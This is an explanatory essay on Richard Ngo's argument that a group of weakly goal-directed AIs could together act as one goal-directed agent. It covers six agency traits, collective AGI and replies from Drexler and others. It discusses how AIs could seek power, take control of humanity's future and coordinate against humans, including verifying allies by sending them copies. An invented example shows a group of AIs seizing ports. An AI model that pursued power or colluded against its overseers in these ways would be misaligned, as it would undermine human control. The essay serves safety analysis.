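# Can many weakly goal-directed AIs form one goal-directed agent? Richard Ngo's argument

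## What Ngo means by a goal-directed agent and by a collective AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs about as well as people across a wide range of tasks. People discussing its dangers have mostly pictured one system with one set of goals. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind research engineer who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that a group of AIs could be a goal-directed agent even if each member was only weakly goal-directed. He made the argument in a few paragraphs of *AGI safety from first principles*, a report of about 15,000 words published that September. To follow it, a reader needs to know what makes a system goal-directed and what a "collective AGI" is, both of which Ngo explains elsewhere.

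### The worry about power

*AGI safety from first principles* examines what Ngo calls the "second species" argument. Humans control the Earth because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AIs become better than people at these things and don't want to obey, humanity could become the planet's second most powerful species. Ngo breaks this argument into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; those AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; those goals will conflict with human ones; and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. At the end of the report, he ranks his confidence in each claim, assuming the earlier ones hold. He is least confident in the second, which is the claim that the argument about groups bears on.

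Why would an AI with large goals want power? The philosopher Nick Bostrom's answer is the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals. Staying in existence, gathering resources, developing technology and improving oneself are the usual examples. An AI that wants to cure a disease and an AI that wants to win a war would both do better with more computers, and neither gets far if somebody switches it off. Ngo calls an agent "influence-seeking" if it pursues power either as a means like this or for its own sake. (AIs might also gain power without aiming at it, for instance because people hand it to them, but the report mostly leaves that case aside.)

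Ngo thinks the thesis applies to fewer systems than people often assume. A system's final goals must be large enough for extra power to help, and the system must identify the useful intermediate goals and pursue them even when they lead to extreme outcomes. He calls this combination goal-directed agency. Human ambition may be a poor guide to whether a very intelligent machine would have it. People save money and seek promotion all the time, but evolution also gave them a direct drive towards power, so it is hard to tell how much of their ambition comes from reasoning about what power is for.

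One reader of the report objected with a thought experiment in which an AI has the sole, seemingly modest goal of settling a mathematical conjecture, and causes a catastrophe by converting the Solar System into computers to do it. Ngo replied that the thought experiment leaves out the hard part, which is what it means to "give" an AI a goal. Suppose developers reward an AI for solving maths problems in a setting where it can only think and can never seize more resources. It might come away with the goal of solving problems by any means possible, or with the goal of solving them by thinking. He compared the second case to a person who wants to put a cup on a table, but would shrug and give up if this somehow required world peace. Ngo was unsure which kind of goal training would produce. He conceded that "large-scale" was perhaps a bad name for the property he had in mind, because it depends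 on how the agent thinks about the goal as well as on the goal itself. The clarification helps, but it also makes the property harder to check from outside, because two AIs could describe their goal in the same words and differ in whether they would pursue it by any means possible.

### Why intelligence alone is not enough

Ngo thinks agency is a set of capabilities that a system has to develop during training, and that it won't appear unless training selects for it. His main evidence is Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills people find hardest are often the easiest for machines, and vice versa. An AI that does scientific research might therefore be easier to build than one with anything like human desires. In 2020 he could imagine language models improving until they answered questions no human could, while having none of the marks of agency. He compares such models to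 the human visual system, which does a great deal of useful processing but isn't very goal-directed in its own right.

Ngo also gives reasons why AIs might become goal-directed. Human intelligence grew out of the need to act in an open-ended world, and an AI that learns in a rich simulated environment will tend to do better if it thinks about the long-term effects of its actions. Competition with other AIs in training could strengthen this tendency. Goal-directed AIs are more useful to customers, so companies have a reason to prefer training methods that produce them, and an AI that can modify itself has a reason to make itself more agentic. These reasons are consistent with the claim that agency has to be selected for, but they make that claim less comforting, because much ordinary training may select for it.

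*Commentary on AGI Safety From First Principles*, a critical reply, grants that a superintelligent system could lack agency but doubts that such a system will be built first, arguing that agentic systems develop more efficiently. It adds that a non-agentic system is easy to make part of an agentic one. For example, a mediocre stock-trading AI could query a superintelligent question-answerer about how to maximise profit. This second argument is stronger because it requires only that somebody connect two systems, while the efficiency argument is a guess that Ngo's own examples count against.

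### Six traits

Ngo considered three existing accounts of agency before offering his own. In the first, expected utility maximisation, an agent picks the option with the best average outcome by its own preferences. Practically any behaviour fits this description, so it predicts little. The second, Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", treats a system as having beliefs and goals when that helps to predict it, but this works only for someone who already knows roughly which goals to expect. Ngo found the third more promising. It is Evan Hubinger and colleagues' account of "mesa-optimisers", trained systems that search internally for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. But he found "explicitly represented" hard to apply even to a human brain, and the definition does not distinguish a simple optimising procedure from a planner such as a person.

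His alternative lists abilities that a goal-directed system would have to use.

| Trait | What the system does | A system that lacks it, at least in part |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model with a sophisticated picture of the world that leaves out the model itself |
| Planning | Considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that only ever considers splitting a question into subproblems and solving them in turn |
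| Consequentialism | Decides which plan is best by the value of the outcomes | A person who keeps to a moral rule whatever the results |
| Scale | Takes account of effects over large distances and long periods | An agent that cares only about small, local events |
| Coherence | Works as a unit towards the single plan it judges best | A person whose impulses and considered judgement conflict, or whose goals keep changing |
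| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | An AI that can carry out a plan from a larger team but cannot rethink it very well |

Each trait is a spectrum, and a system can score high on some and low on others. A calculator probably has none of them. A GPS navigator is slightly consequentialist, because it reroutes drivers around congestion. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to varying degrees, and the AGI that people have traditionally worried about has all six traits. When another reader doubted that an agent must keep one goal forever, Ngo agreed that it need not, but said it must keep the goal for more than a few minutes and score highly on most of the traits.

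Ngo says a question-answering system could do its job without planning or without consequentialism. The *Commentary on AGI Safety From First Principles* questions this, because a system that answers questions about long-term action has to plan on the questioner's behalf. Ngo could reply that his definitions of these traits concern how a system chooses its own behaviour. A system could work out which plan would suit someone else without choosing its answers for their effects on the world.

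Ngo gives scale special attention because training takes place in small environments. Nobody can train an AI over thousands of realistic decades, so an AI with large-scale goals would have to extend them from smaller ones. Ngo thinks this is likely enough to worry about. Humans evolved in small groups with no selection for caring about distant centuries, yet some now try to shape the far future. Developers will probably want AIs to extend their goals in this way, since an AI that runs a company has to weigh worldwide consequences over years. Ngo finds coherence the most natural trait to apply to groups.

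An AI that scored high on all six traits would not necessarily be dangerous, because the content of its goal matters too. Ngo gives the example of a highly agentic AI that might never seek influence because its goal is to remain subordinate to humans. (The *Commentary* suggests, however, that such an AI might try to arrange a world in which its subordination was certain.) An AI that wanted power for its own sake could seek it even if it lacked many of the traits.

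Ngo calls the list a starting point and doesn't claim that it is precise or complete. It has no units and no rule for adding up the scores, which limits an argument that one system is "more agentic" than another. A group that beats its members on every trait is clearly more goal-directed than they are, but the list alone isn't enough to determine this when the group is better at planning and less coherent.

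### From one AGI to many

Ngo (2020) defines a collective AGI as a system of many AIs that work together much as a group of people does. The definition comes from *AGIs as collectives*, a blog post from May 2020, four months before the report. He first used the term "population AGI", then changed it to match Bostrom's usage. Bostrom's term is "collective superintelligence", which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines as a large number of smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Ngo's definition doesn't require the group to perform that well, but it requires more of the members, each of which must be generally intelligent.

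Ngo compares a collective AGI to humanity as chimpanzees might see it. No single human was ever intelligent enough to take over the world. The threat to chimpanzees came from millions of humans building up a shared culture, which made the human collective far more intelligent than any person in it. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* gives a biological reason for this emphasis on culture. Human brains are very similar to chimpanzee brains and the two species did not take long to diverge, so Ngo prefers explanations of human success that don't require a big change in the brain's underlying algorithms. Other people also often credit culture as the most important single factor in humanity's success, according to *Machine culture*, an article on how intelligent machines affect cultural evolution.

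The comparison supports the idea that a group can have abilities none of its members has. It is weaker as a forecast. In a later debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ngo himself said that a sharp cultural shift had caused part of the human leap and that AI training would not include one. Yudkowsky answered that AIs would have other advantages that humans lacked. The comparison is also only about capability, so it doesn't show whether the human collective has ever had a goal.

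Ngo describes two routes to a collective AGI. Developers might train many AIs together in a shared environment, which he thought reasonably likely. The group's abilities would then depend on more than the intelligence of each AI, because a group that cooperates can do more than any one of its members. Alternatively, developers might train a single AGI and then copy it. Training is expensive but copying a finished model is cheap, and more copies get more work done. If the work produces new knowledge, it also helps to connect the copies so they can share it. Because copying is easy and useful, Ngo wrote in the September report that collective AGIs should be the default expectation for how superintelligence will be deployed.

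This prediction is about deployment and is compatible with training just one system. Ngo drew the distinction in conversation with Daniel Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). Training works well when developers adjust a whole system in response to one feedback signal, because all the parts learn to fit together. This favours a single AGI over many separate ones. But once that AGI exists, there will be copies of it, and people will have to reason about how the copies interact.

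The *Commentary* raises a doubt about the copying route. An AGI that duplicates itself creates something more powerful than itself and partly unpredictable, so it might choose not to, or might copy only components of itself into smaller systems that it supervises. The first powerful and misaligned AGI would probably disempower humans before they could copy it. This claim about humans assumes a very abrupt transition. Ngo told Filan that he expected a noticeable ramp-up, though possibly one too short for governments to respond to. Even a short ramp-up would give companies time to run many copies of whatever systems they had.

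A collective AGI is easy to confuse with two other arrangements. One is a single AGI with many modules, which developers train as a whole on one objective. The other is a network of AI services, each of which handles its own kind of task, as in the "Comprehensive AI Services" model from Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute. Unlike modules, the members of a collective AGI are optimised separately and cooperate because it suits their individual incentives. Unlike modules or services, each member is generally intelligent, can switch roles, and might have large-scale goals of its own.

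The parts of a single AGI fit together more tightly than the members of a collective, so they probably work together more efficiently. Ngo's example is a human with a brain twice the normal size, who would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people collaborating. But a collective is easier to rearrange, because its members could redesign the norms and structures they use to share information, much as people find it easier to improve the rules of a meeting than their own brains.

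Donald Hobson, in a comment on *AGIs as collectives*, thought that many real cases would be an ambiguous mixture of one AI and many. He offered two tests for whether a system counts as several AIs. The first is whether its parts have different ultimate goals, so that it makes sense to model them as players in a game. The second is whether two halves of the system would both keep optimising if someone cut every cable between them. Identical copies with a shared goal, which Ngo's cheaper route would produce, would count as one AI by the first test and several by the second.

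The May post also says that the members of a collective AGI are fairly similar and may start out identical. The September report considers both groups of copies and groups of AIs with different skills, and it treats the degree of specialisation as one factor that determines how goal-directed the whole group is.

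## How a group could be more goal-directed than its members

Ngo published the chapter on goals and agency in *AGI safety from first principles* on 29 September 2020. In its last few paragraphs, under the heading "Groups and agency", he explains why he thinks the six traits can describe a group as well as a single AI. The passage is short and leaves some of the argument unstated.

### The argument step by step

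1. A system is goal-directed to the extent that it has the six traits. Ngo states this.
2. The traits don't have to sit inside a single neural network. Ngo states this too, and it is his reason for applying the traits to groups.
3. Different members can therefore supply different traits, or different parts of the same trait. The reader has to supply this step. Ngo comes closest to it with his example of an inflexible AI that carries out a larger team's plan.
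4. If the members interact in the right way, they unite behind one plan. Ngo states part of this. He says that competition would undermine a group's coherence and that training in cooperation makes a goal-directed group more likely, but the reader has to infer that coherence is what cooperation adds.
5. The group can then be goal-directed even if no member is highly agentic. Ngo states this as something that cooperative training makes more likely.
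6. If the group's goal is large enough for power to help, the group may seek power although no member does. The reader has to supply this step by adding the instrumental convergence thesis to step 5.

Step 2 is easy to accept because people seem to work this way. The visual system in Ngo's comparison is part of a person who is far more goal-directed. The *Commentary* warns that language models don't share the visual system's history of evolving together with the rest of the brain, which may have limited what the visual system could become. A builder could therefore attach a very capable language model to an agent that never developed alongside it. This difference also weakens the analogy as support for step 4, because evolution shaped the parts of a brain to fit together, while separate AIs have to find some other way to unite.

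Step 5 also claims less than it first seems to, because "not highly agentic" can describe members with a fair amount of goal-directedness. Ngo did not claim that a goal-directed group could form from members with none at all. He warns that the relationship between a group's goal-directedness and its members' may not be straightforward, since it depends on how the members interact.

### What the members learned about each other

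Ngo considers the amount and kind of experience the members had with one another during training to be one of the key variables. He does not explain why learning to cooperate would make the group more goal-directed, but the reason is probably coherence, which he told a reader requires the whole system to work towards its goal. AIs that had practised together would know which member to consult, what to report, and when to drop their own idea for a better one, and they could learn this without having ambitious goals.

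Ngo expects training to involve some competition, however. In a later post, *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, he says one reason developers might want it is that competitors always set each other challenges of roughly the right difficulty. Such challenges were crucial in training AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and OpenAI Five, which plays a team video game. But competition would make the group less cohesive. It might also increase short-term influence-seeking, because each member would have learned to pursue influence to beat the others.

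An AI with rivals does better if it considers more plans, looks further ahead and adapts faster than they do. So competition probably makes the members more goal-directed and the group less coherent, which narrows the gap between the group and its members.

A group that lacks coherence can still be dangerous. Ngo's example is humanity, which took over the world over thousands of years without a unified plan. Many individuals expanded their own influence in limited ways, such as by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further afield. Ngo uses this example to illustrate what internal competition can do, so it is poor evidence that a collective can be a goal-directed agent. However, it does show that a collective might not need to be one to end up in control.

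Cooperation may not extend beyond the group. Readers of *Eight claims* discussed whether AIs that learn among other AIs would become honest. One argued that humans evolved honesty because it benefited groups, and that an AI developing alone among humans would face no such pressure. The reader thought AIs that develop together could face it. If that is right, the members might learn to be reliable partners to one another without becoming any more honest with people.

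The AIs might also never have interacted during training. Cooperation would then depend on whether they could generalise from the skills they already had. Ngo finds this case hard to imagine because human brains are so well adapted to group life. In *Eight claims*, he says the AIs' general intelligence should allow them to learn to work together, although earlier practice would make this easier.

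If humans and aligned AGIs (those whose goals suit humans) hold most of the power, AGIs with other goals might also have a motive to coordinate against them. Their success would depend on the coordination mechanisms they could design. An AI could send a potential ally a copy of itself to inspect, which no human can do. But an AI would find it harder than a human to prove its sincerity by risking physical harm, and as agents become more intelligent, lying might become easier relative to detecting lies.

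The prospect of gaining power by joining forces only helps to explain how AIs that already want power might combine. If AIs with no use for power formed a group, it would probably be because somebody connected them, most likely a company that found the combination useful.

### Specialists and copies

Ngo's other variable is how specialised the agents are, rather than how many there are. He says a group of agents with different skills could be "much more agentic than any individual agent within it". He expects copies of the same agent, by contrast, to understand each other very well and largely share goals, so examining the original might be enough to predict how goal-directed the group will be.

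Ngo mentions this partly because it could be useful for safety. If a group is highly agentic only when all its specialists are present, people could deploy some of them without the rest.

Ngo has said different things about how far people can trust copies of an AI. In a comment under *Eight claims*, he wrote that someone might be confident that an AI was not working against them without being confident about 1,000 copies working together. In 2022 he told Filan that if the first AGI is aligned then a collection of its copies will be too, and that researchers should solve the problem for one system before relying on interactions between many. Both remarks are about whether the AIs' goals are good, not how goal-directed the AIs are. But the comment leaves more room for interaction to change what copies do. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson similarly argues from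 real cases that the safety properties of individual agents often fail to carry over to a group.

### An illustration with invented scores

Suppose a shipping company connects three AIs to speed up deliveries. Each is intelligent enough to learn the others' jobs but has learned only its own.

The forecaster reads a proposed plan and estimates its effects, including those on other continents or many years away. It never proposes or chooses anything. The planner writes thousands of possible plans, some of them very long, and can sort them by any number attached to them. The monitor watches what happens, works out which changes the group caused, and calls for a new round of planning when the forecasts prove wrong. Ordinary software carries out whichever plan ranks highest.

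For comparison, the company also runs 1,000 copies of an AI that answers questions by splitting them into subproblems. Each copy does the same job on different questions. The scores below run from 0 to 5 and are made up.

| Trait | Forecaster | Planner | Monitor | All three connected | One question-answerer | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Planning | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
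| Consequentialism | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Flexibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The connected group gets its planning from the planner and its self-awareness from the monitor. Its consequentialism and scale come from the link between the forecaster and the planner, since no member has much of either trait. The planner has no information about the effects of its plans until it sorts them by the estimates of the forecaster, which makes no choices itself. The group then chooses plans for their distant outcomes. That is enough for Ngo's trait of scale, which only requires that expected long-term or large-scale effects sometimes change what a system does now. Flexibility similarly comes from the link between the monitor and the planner. Someone who tested the three AIs separately would find the planning ability but could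 easily miss the other traits.

This example also makes step 6 of the argument easier to see. One of the planner's thousands of options might be to buy up the ports. If the forecaster estimates that this would speed up deliveries more than any other option, it goes to the top of the list, and the group sets out to control the ports although no member had that goal. A planner that could only suggest new routes would not have proposed this.

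The group's score for coherence depends on its members having learned to cooperate. If the forecaster had instead learned to compete with other forecasters for the planner's attention, it might exaggerate its estimates, and the group would then follow plans that nobody had good reason to think were best.

The 1,000 copies can answer about 1,000 times as many questions as a single copy. For most of the traits, though, every copy has the same score, so the group's score is the same whether one takes the highest, lowest or average. Coherence may even fall, because the copies work on separate questions with no common plan. Sharing what they learn could make them more knowledgeable, but it alone would not make them choose actions for their outcomes.

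The two cases become hard to tell apart once the company gives the copies different roles. It could run three copies of one model and tell one to forecast, another to plan and the third to monitor. If the model was good enough at each job, the copies would form much the same group as the three specialists. This fits Ngo's definition of a collective AGI, whose members can play multiple roles.

Examining the original would still help predict how such a group behaves, but only if the examiner tested it in every role it might be given and looked at how the roles connect. Copying a model doesn't help if it lacks a trait because it can't do what the trait requires, but a trait that is missing only because nobody has set the model up for it is much easier to add. The *Commentary* makes a similar point about single systems, that making a competent system agentic is far easier than making an incompetent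 one competent.

### Did Ngo change his mind?

In May 2020, Ngo seemed to hold the opposite view. He wrote in *AGIs as collectives* that a collective AGI would probably be less agentic than a single AGI of equivalent intelligence, because its members might pursue different goals. He called the question tricky.

The May and September claims are compatible because they compare the group with different things. In May, Ngo compared a collective with one AGI that could do as much intellectual work as all the members combined, especially high-level work such as scientific research and strategic decisions. In September, he compared a group with its own members, each of which can do much less. If a typical member scored 1 for overall goal-directedness, the group 3, and the single AGI 5, both claims would be true.

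The May comparison is more useful to a developer deciding whether to build one large system or many smaller ones, while the September comparison matters more to someone who has tested each member and wants to know whether the results will hold for the group. Even in May, Ngo allowed that interactions could make a collective more goal-directed. He suggested that competition among its members could push the group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees. This seems to conflict with his later point that competition undermines coherence, unless the danger comes from members separately pursuing influence rather than from a goal the group shares.

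### Where the group's goal comes from

In the shipping example, the company supplied the goal. Without that goal, the planner would have no basis for sorting its list. Ngo doesn't explain where a group would get a large-scale goal if none of its members had one, and this is the most serious gap in the argument. The six traits describe how a system pursues a goal, but a system could have the abilities they require and still lack a goal.

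Developers might give a group a goal by rewarding it as a whole. Ngo's definition from May excludes groups whose members all train together on a single objective, but it may allow groups whose members learn separately and are each rewarded for the group's results. Training agents well in this second way is difficult. Ngo cites a problem that Sunehag and colleagues discussed in 2017, in which an agent starting to learn a new skill can get in the way of the others, so the reward falls and the agent learns to stop trying.

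Even if the training worked, the group might not end up with a goal of its own. Ngo distinguishes a system's design objective, what its designers or evolution selected it to do well, from the system's own goals. Insects contribute to complex societies because evolution gave them the right instincts, without needing to understand what those instincts achieve. A group of AIs could likewise become very good at raising a company's profits without anything in the group aiming at profit.

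Ngo's explanation of how goals become large is also hard to apply to a group. He thinks that an agent frames its goals in terms of its own concepts, and that the goals expand as it applies those concepts to new situations. For example, an AI that was always rewarded for gathering resources might come to want as many as possible. This explanation assumes that something holds the concept. If a single member holds it, that member may already have the large-scale goal, in which case the group isn't made up only of weakly goal-directed AIs. The concept could instead be stored in something the members share, such as a written plan they all consult and revise, but Ngo doesn't discuss this possibility.

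The group's goal could come more simply from an operator, who might tell it to speed up deliveries around the world over the next ten years. In the *Commentary*'s example of a mediocre trading AI that consults a superintelligent question-answerer, one of the members supplies the goal instead. The group doesn't have to come up with a goal in either case, but to be goal-directed in Ngo's sense, it would have to pursue the goal even to extreme outcomes. His example of a person who would give up on moving a cup if it required world peace suggests that many AIs might not do this.

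Dividing up the work could weaken that restraint. The person gives up because they see how little the cup matters and how absurd the plan has become. In the shipping group, the forecaster gets one proposal at a time and may not be told its purpose, while the planner may get only the numbers attached to its list. Perhaps no member would have enough information to decide to stop. This is speculative, but it is one way a group could follow an instruction further than any of its members would.

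The members' own aims might also add up to something larger. A thousand AIs that each wanted faster deliveries in one district could transform shipping across a continent, just as humans transformed the world while pursuing much smaller ambitions. But the group would not yet have a large-scale goal, because its members might block each other's roads and have no view about the continent as a whole. To have one, the group would need a way to settle on a single ranking of plans, such as a vote or a bargain, and a way to make its members stick to the result.

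## Objections and rival views

### Were the European conquerors one agent?

A thousand AIs that block one another's roads hardly look like a single agent. Some early readers of Ngo's report doubted that even a group that achieves its goals should be called an agent. Ngo later published their comments on his draft as *Commentary on AGI Safety From First Principles*, which is separate from the critical reply with nearly the same title.

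In a discussion of the European conquest of the Americas, Ngo suggested modelling the many Europeans as a single agent with the large-scale goal of conquering territory. He noted that the model broke down when Europeans went to war with each other, because the system as a whole was then only wasting resources. But he thought this might not matter. If they had fought each other enough, they would have threatened nobody else, so even their low level of agency as a group was sufficient to explain why they were dangerous.

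Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, expected a lot of pushback against attributing "collective" agency to a historical civilisation. He attributed the conquest partly to strategy and coordination, partly to science and technology, and largely to weaknesses in how the native societies kept themselves stable. His main example was smallpox, which has no agency. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had just read three history books on the period, thought disease explained only about 10% of the outcome, technology 50%, experience and organisation 30%, and luck 10%. He pointed out that Europeans also colonised India, Indonesia, the Philippines and Africa, where disease either made no difference or hurt the Europeans more. Tallinn accepted this as a strong argument.

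Tallinn's concession was only about disease, however. Kokotajlo's list includes no goal that Europeans shared, and he mentioned elsewhere in the comments that the conquistadors fought and killed each other while conquering Mexico and Peru. Ngo also infers too much. Constant infighting would have made the Europeans harmless, but this shows only that they had to leave each other alone for long enough to conquer others. Two armies can leave each other alone, and each conquer its own neighbours, without sharing a goal.

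### A stricter test

Philosophers have worked out more carefully when a group counts as an agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent must represent how things are, represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on the second in light of the first.

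List argues from scientific explanation that some groups really meet these conditions. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents that maximise profit, and scholars of international relations explain the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. If scientists cannot explain something's behaviour without assuming it has a certain property, they have a provisional reason to believe that it does. So there is a provisional reason to believe that firms and states are agents.

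The same test excludes many groups. The pedestrians on a street are not an agent, and neither are workers on strike or villagers who cooperate to provide some public good, even if they share intentions. Disagreement doesn't exclude a group, as long as observers still need the group's agency to explain what it does overall. By this standard, the objection to Ngo's model is that a historian can explain the conquest through particular expeditions and kingdoms, not that Europeans fought wars among themselves. The Spanish state is a much better candidate for an agent than "the Europeans" are.

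The three connected AIs in the shipping example meet List's conditions for group agency fairly well. The forecasts represent the world, the rule for ranking plans represents the group's goals, and the software acts on the result. Neither the forecaster's aims nor the planner's alone could explain the choice of plan. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) similarly cites List and Pettit in arguing that AIs short of AGI can form group agents, as people do in corporations. But List's conditions are much less demanding than Ngo's six traits. A parish council could meet them while caring about nothing beyond the parish, so a group that meets them may still be far from dangerous.

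### How a group can decide what its members reject

Someone could accept all this and still suspect that talk of a group's beliefs is shorthand for its members' beliefs. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronize their intentions. List and Pettit's best answer to the suspicion is the discursive dilemma, a problem about voting.

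Suppose three AIs vote on whether the shipping company should buy a port. Company policy is to buy if the price is fair (p) and owning the port would speed up deliveries (q).

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second AI | Yes | No | No |
| Third AI | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each AI is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". A group that adopted the majority view on every question would contradict itself. It could avoid this by voting only on p and q and deducing the rest from those votes, but then it would buy the port against the judgement of two of its three members.

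The result is starker if the policy also requires that the purchase be legal. If each of the three AIs doubts a different condition, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the group buys the port even though each member would have refused. More generally, List says that the members' views may determine what the group thinks even when the group's view on a question doesn't depend only on the members' views on that question.

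Anyone who asked the three AIs separately whether to buy the port would therefore be misled about what the group will do. But the dilemma concerns judgements rather than goals. The group's goal still comes from the company's policy, so the example doesn't show a group acquiring a goal of its own.

The dilemma cannot arise among copies that all judge alike. Every row of the table would be the same, so the majority's row would be identical and just as consistent. This supports Ngo's view that copies are easier to predict from the original than specialists are from one another. But copies stop judging alike once they read different documents or play different roles. A language model's output is also usually partly random, so two copies can disagree even with the same information.

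### Where one AI ends and another begins

Donald Hobson, in a comment on *AGIs as collectives*, used iterated distillation and amplification to illustrate the blurred line between one AI and many. In this proposed training method, a model learns to imitate a person helped by many copies of an earlier model. The result is a single neural network, but if the imitation loses nothing, it behaves like an enormous number of people consulting one another.

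Copying makes it even harder to say what counts as one AI, because developers can duplicate an AI at any moment. Hobson lists degrees to which two AIs can be related, from exact duplicates, to ones that share a network but have separate memories, to ones with different designs. He compares the problem to deciding which icy lumps in the Solar System count as planets.

Ngo's claim is interesting only if the members are units that people treat separately in practice, for example because one company trains and tests each of them and another connects them. The claim then doesn't need a sharp natural boundary between the units. Without this condition, anyone could divide a highly goal-directed AI into parts so small that none is goal-directed, and then say that the whole is more agentic than its parts. That would be true of nearly every agent and therefore uninformative.

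### Ngo's later theory of composite agents

After leaving OpenAI, Ngo began work on a theory he calls coalitional agency. It treats every agent as made up of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and that are themselves made up of smaller agents. He wants the theory to apply equally to people, companies, countries and the parts of a mind.

The usual theory of rational choice already has an answer to what a coalition looks like. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under assumptions that look reasonable, a group of expected utility maximisers that merges into one maximiser must pursue a weighted average of its members' utilities. Ngo thinks this is too rigid. Suppose Alice and Bob care only about cake, and each values every extra slice as much as the last. If Alice gets a share *x* and the merged agent gives her utility the weight *w*, it maximises

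*wx* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *x*) = (1 − *w*) + (2*w* − 1)*x*.

Alice gets the whole cake when her weight, *w*, is above one half, and Bob gets it when *w* is below one half. At exactly one half, the merged agent is indifferent between all divisions of the cake, so a tiny incentive could sway it. No weighting makes it value a fair split. One reader replied that someone with Alice's preferences would happily trade a guaranteed share for an even chance of slightly more than twice as much cake. Ngo answered that such deals reward lying during the bargaining, and that whoever loses the gamble has a strong incentive to back out.

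Ngo suggests that members would do better to agree on a procedure that each has an incentive to follow, such as "I cut, you choose", because they could then handle decisions that nobody had foreseen. But he admits that a procedure has no beliefs or goals of its own. He hopes to recover them from a more elaborate arrangement in which the members bet on predictions, bid for the right to carry out plans and vote on values. The betting prices would serve as the group's beliefs and the outcome of the votes as its goals. It is a conjecture that bargaining would lead agents to such an arrangement, and Ngo calls the work vague and tentative.

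Others see the same gap. *Hierarchical Agency* rejects any theory in which agents vote to produce a contract, because a contract is not an agent. In *Open Questions In Collective Agency*, Hallgren (2025) writes that no foundational theory yet predicts when a collection of parts will become a unified agent with its own goals.

The later work improves on the 2020 argument by describing how members with separate aims might settle on a ranking of plans and stick to it, which the thousand district-level delivery AIs had no way of doing. It also treats internal conflict as normal in agents, so conflict within a group is weaker evidence against the group being an agent. But the theory starts with members that already have goals, so it explains little about a forecaster that has no goals.

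### Services that stay separate

Eric Drexler accepts that people could combine AI systems into an agent, but questions whether they are likely to. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he calls it strange to think that a set of AI services would necessarily or naturally collapse into an agent, even if each service were superintelligent.

Drexler argues that there is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and that rational agents dealing with each other can end up with a result that is worse for all of them than another they could have had. Customers may also want their services to disagree, for instance by having one propose actions and another criticise them. Secret cooperation between services is avoidable because many of them can be fixed functions. For example, a system that takes in an action and returns a predicted outcome can be extremely intelligent without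 being able to negotiate or adjust its answers to suit another system's purposes. Drexler's most basic objection is to drawing a boundary around several agents and calling them one, because this leaves out the option of taking a question to a competing agent.

The forecaster in the shipping example is the kind of fixed function Drexler has in mind. It never negotiates with the planner, but the group still chooses plans for their distant effects because the planner sorts its list by the forecaster's numbers. Preventing collusion is therefore not enough to prevent a group agent. Drexler himself says that combinations of services could implement any agent, up to a unitary AGI, and that the unintended emergence of troublesome agent behaviour must be a real concern. He expects researchers to run into unwanted interactions between services routinely, and so to have experience of them by the time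 the services are very powerful.

Ngo's claim that a group of AIs could be a goal-directed agent is compatible with Drexler's claim that it need not be. Whether a group becomes one in practice depends on how companies connect their systems. Drexler would probably have the shipping company add a model that predicts whether people would approve of each outcome, along with a rival forecaster to check the first. He would also limit the task in space, time and scope. If the system gets no reward for distant effects and is penalised for using resources or causing side effects, optimising harder makes unwanted consequences less likely. Drexler compares this to engineering, where a bus built to carry passengers will never set a land speed record.

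In Ngo's terms, such limits would keep the group's score for scale low, but only if somebody applies them to the whole group. The forecaster and the planner each use few resources and have no side effects worth penalizing. The purchase of the ports appears only in the plan they produce together. A company that asks for faster deliveries worldwide over ten years has also chosen a task without the limits Drexler relies on. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses Drexler's model alongside the pressures towards agentic, power-seeking systems. Those pressures may also push companies to join services together.

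### Does an aligned AI make an aligned group?

Ngo has made the best case that groups change little for alignment. He told Filan in 2022 that copies of an AGI would be aligned if the original was, and misaligned if it wasn't. A large collection of AGIs therefore offers little more safety than one. He rejected the suggestion that AIs might keep each other in check so well that nobody needs to solve alignment for a single AI. He thought that if researchers had guarantees about what one system would do, they could work up to many.

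A reader made a similar point in the discussion under *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*. The reader argued that the post's claims about deployment gave people working on AI governance reasons to care about multiple AIs, but didn't require technical alignment research to look beyond a single AGI. Ngo agreed and changed his wording. He still expected companies to deploy AGIs as collectives but didn't think this should significantly change alignment research, though he said further thought might reveal ways it should.

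Another claim in the post is that poor coordination between AGIs is a major source of existential risk. The AI researcher Andrew Critch defends this claim even for AGIs that are each aligned with their own users, citing the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices. Ngo thought that nobody had yet convincingly explained why interactions between many aligned AIs might be catastrophic. A reader more sympathetic to Critch's claim suggested that the times when states nearly started a nuclear war would be a better example.

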